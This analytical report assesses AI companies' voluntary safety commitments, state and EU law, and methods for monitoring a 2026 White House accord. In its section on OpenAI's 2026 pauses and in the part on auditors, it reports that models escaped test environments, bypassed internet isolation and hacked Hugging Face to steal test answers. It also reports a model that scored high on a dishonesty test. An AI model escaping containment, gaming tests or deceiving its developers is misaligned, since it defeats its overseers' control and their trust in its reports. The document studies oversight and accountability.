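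The Midas Project has documented a more awkward case at Google, whose framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, but later added that Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and the Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

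If the inference is right, Google's first answer was wrong. But the commitment, as Gallagher quotes it, requires Google to carry out evaluations, not necessarily to publish them at once, so Google may have kept it. The strongest criticism is that for seven days users had no way to tell whether it had.

OpenAI's dispute was about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. It was the first model the company classified as High risk in cybersecurity. For models at that level that the company uses internally on a large scale, the 2025 framework lists safeguards against misalignment, meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against their intentions. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that can also act alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

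The text mostly supports the critics' reading. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in OpenAI's explanation of the risk, but the adjacent list of required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's reading has some basis, since the explanation presumably bears on the purpose of the safeguards. But no independent body could settle the question before the release, so OpenAI's interpretation prevailed.

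xAI made a promise with less room for interpretation. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, by Gallagher's account, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. It explained that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with coding models, since they often act by themselves. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That could mean that xAI had made it more honest, or that xAI had adjusted it until it passed, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two.

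Press coverage can make such promises sound firmer than they are. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI would publish reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model. Under the framework, however, those reports go to an internal advisory group. OpenAI promises to publish only "information" about its results for major releases, and it may redact or summarise that information.

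### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's decision to stop some of its training in the summer of 2026 is the best candidate for a promise kept when keeping it required a real sacrifice.

- July: two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks.
- 7 August: OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model not involved in the hack, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.
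- 18 August: OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run remained on hold.
- 28 August: it restarted the large run.
- 1 September: it formally rated Astra as Critical, and in the same post judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

OpenAI described these steps in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios confirmed the slowdown in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and quoted a White House official who said the company had informed the government voluntarily.

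According to OpenAI, its two-week pause in training followed the Hugging Face hack and was meant to make its training systems more secure. The formal Critical rating came weeks later, after the large run had restarted. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) was therefore only partly right to connect the pause to the framework's promise to stop development at the Critical level. It also reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The narrower step of 7 August followed most directly from the framework.

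Whether OpenAI kept its promise is also debatable. It had promised in the framework to "halt further development", but some small-scale training of Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI can point out that the halt lasts only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it had been specifying them. In its favour, it acted when it could not rule out the Critical level, without waiting for proof. But it also chose when to confirm the rating, and did so only when it was ready to declare the problem solved.

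Some experts thought OpenAI was already late. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported in July that several of them believed the models behind the hack had reached the Critical level. One of them, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnson, conceded that the framework was vague. To reach that level, a model has to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the hack had involved the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether the models met the threshold.

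OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activities it watched. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and planned to restrict the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group at first. A few weeks is short compared with the open-ended halt that the framework seems to describe.

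Anthropic's conduct suggests that OpenAI might have paused even without the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic maintained in mid-August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By 2 September, Anthropic had disclosed a temporary pause of its own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Both companies stopped some training after AI agents had attacked outside systems, although only OpenAI still had a promise to halt, Anthropic having dropped its version six months earlier. Fear of another incident, or of how governments and customers would respond to one, could explain both decisions.

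The framework probably still made some difference. It gave OpenAI a threshold to test Astra against and gave journalists and campaigners a text to hold the company to. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it was still describing a revision as future work. The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which the 2023 framework had put in charge of this work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

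The new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filters, and OpenAI paused training again (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). The company had changed its practice, at some expense, but had not yet achieved the outcome it wanted.

### Which promises held

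The table sorts eight of these promises by their features. All but the first were made by one company alone.

| Promise | When it applies | Cost of keeping it | Can outsiders check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul signatories) | Fixed date | Low | Yes | 12 of 20 published one; xAI's full version was six months late |
| Report on sabotage risk (Anthropic) | More capable new models | Low | Yes | Published for Opus 4.6 |
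| Test models every three months (Anthropic) | Fixed interval | Low | No | Three days late once; interval then doubled |
| Evaluate major updates (Google) | Major updates | Fairly low | Partly | No new results published for a week |
| No deployment above 50% on an honesty test (xAI) | Each release | Possibly high | Yes | Model released at 71.9%; xAI says the limit did not apply |
| Safeguards against misalignment (OpenAI) | High cybersecurity risk | Moderate | Hardly | Disputed |
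| Pause without adequate safeguards (Anthropic) | Danger threshold | High | Hardly | Replaced by a conditional promise |
| Halt at the Critical level (OpenAI) | Danger threshold | High | Partly | Some training paused for several weeks |

How much a promise burdens a company seems to matter most. Among the four less burdensome promises, individual companies' lapses were small or uncertain, and the serious failures were the missing Seoul frameworks. None of the four promises that could delay a release or a training run was kept in full and without dispute. Being easy to check did not ensure that a promise was kept, since xAI exceeded a numerical limit that anyone could compare with its published score. A fixed deadline made it clear which companies were late but did not produce the eight missing frameworks. Only one promise in the table was joint, which is too few to tell whether companies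 keep joint promises better than their own.

The eight promises in the table are a small and unrepresentative sample. Four companies made seven of them, and watchdogs look for failures, so promises that companies kept quietly are less likely to appear. Only one promise led a developer to pause work under its own rules, and that pause came just after a hack that had embarrassed the company.

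## How far the EU findings apply to AI developers

Eight AI promises are too few to show which features make a promise more likely to be kept. The European record is longer, but only some of its findings apply to AI developers. Others depend on federations, trade unions or long deadlines, which have no close equivalent in the AI industry.

### Which findings carry over

| Feature | EU agreements | AI commitments | Does the European evidence apply? |
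|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of law | The Commission held back its own plans while the partners negotiated | Companies made promises while governments considered laws | Mostly |
| Wording | Often broad, especially on stress | Broad, with a few numerical limits | Mostly |
| Reporting | National members described their own actions | Companies describe their own conduct | Yes |
| Sanction for a breach | None | None in the pledges themselves | Yes |
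| Signatory | Federations, for members they cannot command | The developer itself | No |
| Firms involved | Employers in more than two dozen countries | Twenty or fewer per pledge | In part |
| Other party to the deal | Trade unions | None | No |
| Rivalry | Compliance seldom decided which firm won a market | A delay may cost a developer its lead | No |
| Pace | Three years to implement | New models within months | No |
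| Harm from one breach | Mostly confined to one workplace | Possibly felt far beyond the company | No |

A signatory's own report is weak evidence of what it did, and this is the EU finding that carries over best. The problem arises whenever those who made a promise also describe how they kept it, so it applies just as much to an AI developer's account of its own tests.

The European evidence on the threat of law also applies, but it has the same weakness, because it explains signing better than compliance. In the United States, the threat of federal law is now weak. Duball reports that President Trump still opposes federal legislation and that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, considers Congress's earlier AI proposals "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. The bargaining model implies that companies would then accept only measures that burden them little in a deal with the White House.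 But several states and the EU have already legislated, so the same companies face legal duties there.

Prosser's finding that clear duties achieved more than vague ones applies less directly to AI developers, as the example of xAI's numerical limit on model dishonesty shows. Clear wording makes a breach easier to identify, but someone still has to impose consequences for it.

Each AI developer signs for itself, so follow-through doesn't depend on a federation's authority over its members. A missing document is therefore stronger evidence of unwillingness than it was in the EU cases. The Estonian federations may have lacked staff or power over their members, but Mistral needed nobody's permission to publish a safety framework.

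A milder version of the problem exists inside companies, where the people who write safety policies rarely decide on releases. The Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group. It also said it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. But the executives made the promises themselves and have the authority to keep them.

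The Commission's findings on bargaining coverage and national custom do not apply directly to AI developers. Only UNI Europa's warning that firms outside an agreement can undercut those inside it still applies. Careful signatories of the Seoul commitments have to compete with DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed them.

The small number of AI developers should help, since they can watch one another more easily than thousands of employers can. The US nuclear industry's safety body had the same advantage, but its members competed little on price, whereas AI developers compete hard. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower development, told reporters after the September White House meeting that the companies must "win safely".

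The European timetable is much too slow for AI. Clause 12 of the telework agreement allowed three years for implementation, and the Commission evaluated the agreement six years after it was signed. Anthropic made its promise to pause in September 2023 and dropped it 29 months later, before a three-year implementation period would have ended. On the Commission's schedule, an evaluation of the first White House commitments, made in 2023, would appear in 2029.

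Average compliance, which the European evaluations measured, can also mislead when one breach may do great harm. Suppose six developers each release four models a year and keep their safety promises for 95% of releases. If lapses are independent, the chance of at least one among the 24 releases is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Even at 99% compliance, it is about 21%. Most lapses would probably be harmless, but an evaluator needs to know which promise a company broke and how badly, and can't learn either from an average score.

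### Who could take the union's place

European unions did two jobs: they negotiated the text, and their members could notice when nothing happened. Nobody does both for the AI commitments.

Employees are the obvious candidates for the second task. According to a New York Times report that Duball cites, OpenAI ignored concerns that its staff raised about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. The staff had no power to make the company act.

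California and Illinois now forbid developers to punish certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law, and large developers there must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department who sees a problem has to rely on general whistleblower law. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Company culture also matters. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

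Customers could refuse to buy from careless developers, but they may also want fewer restrictions. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic gave up the contract rather than agree, according to the institute. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta moved away from earlier bans on military uses. This suggests a large customer can weaken a commitment as well as support one. Businesses that build products on someone else's model have a more direct interest in its safety. They can now report suspected breaches to the EU through a dedicated channel, which the European Commission announced in August (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

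The evidence for pressure from investors is weaker. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing and said it was unclear which laws might apply. This informs investors of the risk but does not show that they demand better safeguards. Share prices hardly reacted when companies missed their climate targets, which is a reason to expect little pressure from AI investors.

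Insurers could charge careless developers more, but there is little public evidence that insurers have changed a developer's safety practices. The legal uncertainty that Anthropic describes would also make AI premiums hard to calculate, though court rulings may help. For example, OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and a judgment would give insurers a better idea of what such an incident costs.

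Government evaluators have the most power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. The order was based on export controls, not a broken promise, but no union could have stopped a product so quickly. The AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission, can commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

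Some developers want outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Amodei proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access" and that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House that would require such evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that rivals test one another's models before release. Rivals would be motivated to find faults, but also to exaggerate them.

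Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She wants common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The Commission lacked such tools when countries sent no reports. Employees who can speak safely and evaluators who can delay a release would together cover most of what a union does, but a voluntary pledge cannot give evaluators the legal powers they would need.

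### Three state laws

The AI counterpart of extending an agreement to every employer is a law that makes a voluntary practice compulsory. Such a law can impose three quite different duties:

- to publish a safety framework
- to follow the published framework
- to meet a fixed standard that someone other than the company has set.

A company that only has to publish a document can comply even if its staff ignore it. Requiring the company to follow the document makes its promises legally binding, but also gives it a reason to promise less. Only a fixed standard sets a minimum that the company cannot choose for itself.

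California, New York and Illinois impose the first two duties but not the third. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and a late version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
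|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the main duties from January 2028 |
| Publish a framework and follow it | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Meet a fixed safety standard | No | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

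The framework duties apply to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that builds an equally capable model with fewer operations than that would fall outside the laws. California's legislature foresaw something like this and told a state agency to review the definitions every year.

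A framework must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches them, how it protects model weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The laws do not set the thresholds, so a company could choose very high ones and comply fully.

A company may also weaken its own framework. In all three states, if it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose framework promises to halt training at some threshold breaks the law if it keeps training past that threshold, unless it first replaces the promise with a conditional one and explains why. The wording also seems to let a company make the change at once and tell the public up to a month later.

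A company's revised framework must still cover every required topic, and the company may not make materially false statements about whether it follows the framework. New York may add more limits, because a new office in the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's law originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. If a company has an even chance of paying a $1 million penalty for a breach, the expected penalty is $500,000. Delaying a leading model by a few weeks almost certainly costs more. Bad publicity and lawsuits add to the cost of a breach, but the penalty alone would rarely decide whether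 a company complies.

Developers have to report only "critical safety incidents". These usually involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but they also include a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face hack might not have qualified. Large developers must also send the states summaries of the risks from models in internal use, normally every three months, and the public does not get this information.

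Illinois adds an audit, in which the auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any deviations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. In the late version of the bill, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result.

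These are sensible precautions, but the auditor still checks the company against the company's own framework rather than a fixed limit. The chemical industry's compulsory audits had the same weakness. Illinois has one advantage because its attorney general can use evidence of a breach to seek a penalty.

### The EU code and the law behind it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, was published in July 2025. It is voluntary but backed by law. The European Commission says the code itself "does not impose obligations". Those come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and have applied since 2 August 2025 to companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market. For models already on sale by that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

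Companies with the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, whether or not they signed the code. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of these models, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty to reduce risk is the closest any of these laws comes to a fixed standard. It sets no numerical limit on risk, but a regulator can find a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company followed its own framework.

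Signing the code makes it easier to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code. The Commission says other companies must show compliance another way, such as by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and access to their models. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but gained less by refusing than an employer that ignored the telework agreement, because the Act applies to Meta anyway.

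A signatory may withdraw from the code at any time, just as Anthropic abandoned its pause promise, but it cannot change its duties under the Act.

Article 56 of the Act also contained a threat, because it let the Commission impose common rules if there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025. The drafters missed their first deadline, in May, and published the code about three weeks before the August deadline. National partners similarly signed telework texts just before their reports were due. The comparison is loose, however, because independent experts wrote the code and the companies were only consulted.

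The Commission can also approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that fills in the details of a law. Approval gives the code what the Commission calls "general validity" throughout the EU, and is the closest legal equivalent of extension. In July 2026 the Commission still described the code for general-purpose AI as voluntary. The effect of general validity on a company that refused to sign is also less clear than the effect of extension on a French employer.

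Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, which could outweigh the cost of delaying a model.

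So far the Commission has used these powers cautiously. It calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice". Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the AI Office had 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team. She also described pressure from Washington, where Trump had threatened a "very big price" after the EU announced a fine for Google under a different law.

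The first serious test involves two signatories of the code, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the AI Office was investigating both companies after their agents hacked other firms, although lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

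The prospect of enforcement already seems to have affected what AI developers put in writing. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also concluded that four of the five had weakened their pledges to pause. French companies had responded similarly to government pressure over workplace stress.

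### Should the commitments stay voluntary?

Trump argues that developers are policing themselves well and that their models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. Companies object more to particular rules. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta's Joel Kaplan complained that the EU code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Separate state laws also give developers overlapping duties to reconcile.

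The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they can come first and show legislators what to require. Anthropic published its framework more than two years before California's law took effect, and the legislatures of California and New York described such frameworks as existing industry practice. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, while the companies that signed the White House accord set their first deadlines for December 2026. Companies can also revise a voluntary promise when a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. Johnson's remark about obsolete proposals supports this point, even if one rejects his conclusion.

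Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center takes the opposite view, that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. California's legislature made the narrower claim that some developers did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Eight of the Seoul signatories have no framework, which supports this claim. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the EU to use its powers early because she expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years".

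The need for flexibility is a good argument against fixed technical limits, which may become outdated within months. It is a weak argument against the state laws, because a company can still rewrite its framework whenever it likes. The value of learning first doesn't justify waiting indefinitely either. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents are no longer experiments, and a law can require both without settling how dangerous a model is allowed to be. There is less evidence on whether legislators should also set fixed safety standards, because none has yet been enforced under an AI law.

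OpenAI's support for compulsory evaluators is consistent with the free-rider problem, since a company that intends to behave carefully gains if its rivals must do the same. But the American rules may not last. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws such as the one in Illinois, and Congress has already tried to override state AI rules. California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, no American law would require developers to follow their own frameworks, though the EU's rules would still apply to models they sell in the EU.

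## How to monitor AI safety commitments

Most evaluators of voluntary commitments started after it had become hard to find out what a company or country was doing before it signed. Monitors of the White House accord of September 2026 can start on time, because its first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027.

### What the six companies signed

President Trump published the accord on 29 September 2026. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency story that quotes much of the text. The accord is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

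Five chief executives signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, and Trump also signed. Webindia123 reported that Musk represented xAI, while TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) named SpaceX. Both names refer to the same AI business, because SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026. The difference matters slightly for monitoring because the accord requires a board committee, and a monitor needs to know which company's board must have one.

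Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 White House commitments. All six signatories are American, so the accord also leaves out Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The accord has four points, described in its text as layers of controls and audits. It contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on five deadlines with the administration's AI task force. The table combines the September text, as Webindia123 reported it, with the deadlines Stan listed.

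| What the companies promised in September | What they must do first |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January |
| An internal team with the power to make sure the controls work and problems get fixed | Form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December |
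| An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Hire an external auditor by 31 December |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed | Aim to hold a committee meeting to review compliance by 31 January |

All five deadlines are for preparations. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had tested any controls. Holding the board meeting by 31 January is only an aim, so a company that misses that date has not broken a promise.

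The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, but set no dates. None of the four points requires them to publish their auditors' findings. The accord has no penalty, and the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) described it as "nonbinding" even after the companies had agreed on the deadlines.

### Eight steps

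A monitor of this accord, or of any similar promise, could work as follows.

1. Archive the text and log every change to it.
2. Split each promise into indicators, which are yes-or-no or graded tests.
3. Decide before the deadline what evidence will count.
4. Record practice and outcomes separately from paperwork.
5. Count silence as a result of its own.
6. Estimate what would have happened without the promise.
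7. Verify a sample of the claims through someone with access to the company.
8. Publish the results with the evidence, and repeat the exercise on fixed dates.

A university group or a non-profit could do most of this from public material, but verification requires the company's cooperation or a government's powers.

### Keeping a record of the text

Trump published the accord on Truth Social, and the White House published the deadlines on X. Posts can disappear, so a monitor should save dated copies of both, and of each company's announcements.

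News reports are not a safe substitute for the text of the commitments. Webindia123 reported that companies must ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". Duball quoted the same passage as "in intended ways", which reverses the meaning and is presumably a slip.

The log should set old and new wording side by side and note whether each change makes the promise stricter or looser. It would already have two entries. In September the companies promised an "independent" external auditor, but Stan's list of the December deadlines omits the word "independent". They also promised a team that would make sure problems get fixed, whereas the December team only has to monitor. The companies may well see the deadlines as first steps towards the September promises rather than replacements, but a monitor who kept only the later version would hold them to the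 weaker wording. Outsiders have to keep this log themselves because AI companies have often failed to identify material changes in their own safety frameworks.

### From four points to indicators

The promise about internal controls contains at least five separate promises. Four are to monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it does what its developer intends), each during both training and deployment. The fifth is to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. A company that tests thoroughly before release but does not monitor its models in training would keep only some of these promises, and a single yes-or-no question would not capture that.

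After scoring the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that policymakers address vague promises and complex supply chains. Nvidia's place in the supply chain is complex because it sells chips that other developers use to train their models and also makes its own models. A monitor has to decide in advance whether Nvidia's models count as frontier models. If they do not, some indicators do not apply, and the monitor should leave them out of Nvidia's score instead of awarding automatic points.

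Before seeing any results, the monitor should write down which documents would count as proof for each indicator, who must have issued them, and the cutoff date. Otherwise the monitor may unintentionally adjust the rules to suit the results. Two people should then score every company independently and publish how often they disagreed. If they often disagree about an indicator, its wording is probably too vague to support a public accusation.

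### When is an auditor independent?

The accord does not define "independent auditor". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a critical gap, because two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might have helped design the controls it reviews, or might accept a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, and so has a commercial interest in strict requirements. But the gap is real, and a monitor cannot score the commitment without first defining the term.

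An indicator could use five conditions, most of which follow Desai's recommendations.

| Condition | Test | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|
| No review of its own work | The auditor has not helped to design the company's controls in the past two years | The auditor's signed list of earlier work for the company |
| No stake in the result | It owns no shares in the company, earns under 10% of its revenue from it, and gets the same fee whatever it finds | The fee terms and a statement from the auditor |
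| Adequate scope | It examines every kind of control in the accord, or lists what it left out | The published scope |
| Enough access | It can read test logs, question staff and examine models in internal use | The contract terms, and a list of any requests the company refused |
| Freedom to report | It reports directly to the board committee and publishes a summary, which the company may redact only for security | The contract terms, and a summary with the redactions marked |

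The grades then run from 0 to 3:

- 0: the company has named no auditor.
- 1: it has named one, but outsiders cannot tell whether the auditor has a conflict of interest.
- 2: published evidence rules out both conflicts of interest, meaning earlier design work and a stake in the result.
- 3: the auditor also has adequate scope, enough access and freedom to report.

A company that names a well-known firm as its auditor on 31 December and publishes nothing else gets a 1, because it has met the December deadline but has not shown that it kept the September promise. Calling the auditor "independent" in a press release does not raise the grade.

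The two-year and 10% limits are judgement calls, and stricter ones could leave too few qualified monitors. Few organisations know how to test a frontier model, and several of those have already worked with developers. If the limits exclude all of them, companies will have to hire people who are independent but do not understand the systems. A monitor could reasonably relax the limits for small research groups that disclose their earlier work.

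Desai also recommends accreditation "where appropriate". This would help customers who can't judge an auditor for themselves, but it favours established assurance firms over research groups. Desai accepts that neither experience with internal controls nor technical skill qualifies anyone to assess every aspect of an AI system. It therefore seems better to record whether an auditor is accredited than to require accreditation.

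Companies may also cite an existing standard. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions a framework for AI audits that the startup AIUC developed with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms, and released in 2025. Desai reported that AIUC and the accountants' body AICPA now combine certification under this standard with SOC 2, a common examination of a company's internal controls, and that they retest AI agents every quarter. Quarterly testing suits products that change quickly. But a certificate shows only that a company passed the standard's tests, so a monitor still has to compare those tests with the dangers in the accord.

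### Paperwork, practice and outcomes

Many of the promised controls existed before the accord, and they did not always work. Deutscher pointed out that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. OpenAI would still have earned a point on an indicator based only on whether it had such a mechanism.

The table applies this distinction to two more deadlines.

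| | Internal safety team | Minimum internal standards |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 31 December 2026 | 31 January 2027 |
| Question | Can a named team make the company fix a control that does not work? | Does every control have a measurable minimum, and does the company's newest model meet it? |
| Paperwork | A mandate that names the team's head and gives the team this power | A dated document that states the minimum for each control |
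| Practice | At least one dated case in which the team found a fault and the company fixed it | Test records for the newest model, which the auditor has read |
| Outcome | Days between finding a serious fault and fixing it | Times a model entered a system it had no permission to use |
| What does not count | A new name for an existing team | A statement that standards "are in place" |

Each row from paperwork to outcome gets its own result. A company could have a mandate on 31 December but no practice yet, which would be normal for a new team and no reason for criticism. The same gap a year later would be more worrying.

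The deadline listed in the standards indicator applies to the companies' own internal standards, so a company can meet it easily by setting a very low minimum. Better evidence cannot fix this weakness, which the chemical industry's audits also had. A monitor should therefore publish the six sets of standards side by side, which at least shows which company has chosen the lowest, and should grade strictness separately from compliance.

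### Silence in the score

Suppose that in February 2027 a monitor scores six companies on each of the accord's five deadlines, which gives 30 cells. The figures below are invented and are not a forecast.

| Deadline | Met | Missed | Unreported | Met, as a share of reported cells | Met, as a share of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | 5 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 83% |
| External auditor | 4 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 67% |
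| Roadmap for controls | 5 | 1 | 0 | 83% | 83% |
| Minimum standards | 2 | 1 | 3 | 67% | 33% |
| Board committee meeting | 2 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 33% |
| Total | 18 | 3 | 9 | 86% | 60% |

Compliance is 86% if the monitor excludes cases where a company reported nothing, and 60% if it includes them in the total. The true rate could be anywhere from 60%, if none of the unreported commitments were kept, to 90%, if all of them were. A monitor should publish that range along with the counts of kept, broken and unreported commitments.

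Excluding unreported cells also hides where the problems are. Between the December and January deadlines, the share that companies met fell from 88% to 80% among reported cells, but from 78% to 33% among all cells. The board meeting gets a perfect score among reported cells, although only two of the six companies have shown that they held one.

Before recording a company as silent, the monitor should send all six companies the same short form, much as the silica industry gives all its sites the same instructions, and allow two weeks for a reply. If a company does not answer, the monitor should publish that fact. The EU telework agreement had no such step for national federations that sent no report to Brussels.

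Companies have good reason not to disclose some security measures. For these, the auditor can read the evidence and tell the monitor only whether the company met the indicator. The monitor can then change the cell from "unreported" to "met" or "missed" without anyone publishing a sensitive document.

### What would have happened anyway

Deutscher reported that the six companies had already implemented several of the practices in the accord. Without a baseline, a monitor would credit the accord with those practices too. A monitor can avoid this by applying the same indicators to what each company had in place on 28 September 2026, the day before the signing. This is easiest to do soon, while the old web pages and policies are still easy to find.

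Each indicator that a company meets then gets one of three labels: already in place, required or planned for another reason, or new. The second label will often apply. For example, New York's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework from January 2027, so a document on internal standards published that month may be more a response to that law than to the White House accord. Anthropic had also promised seven months before the accord to commission an outside review of its main procedures about once a year.

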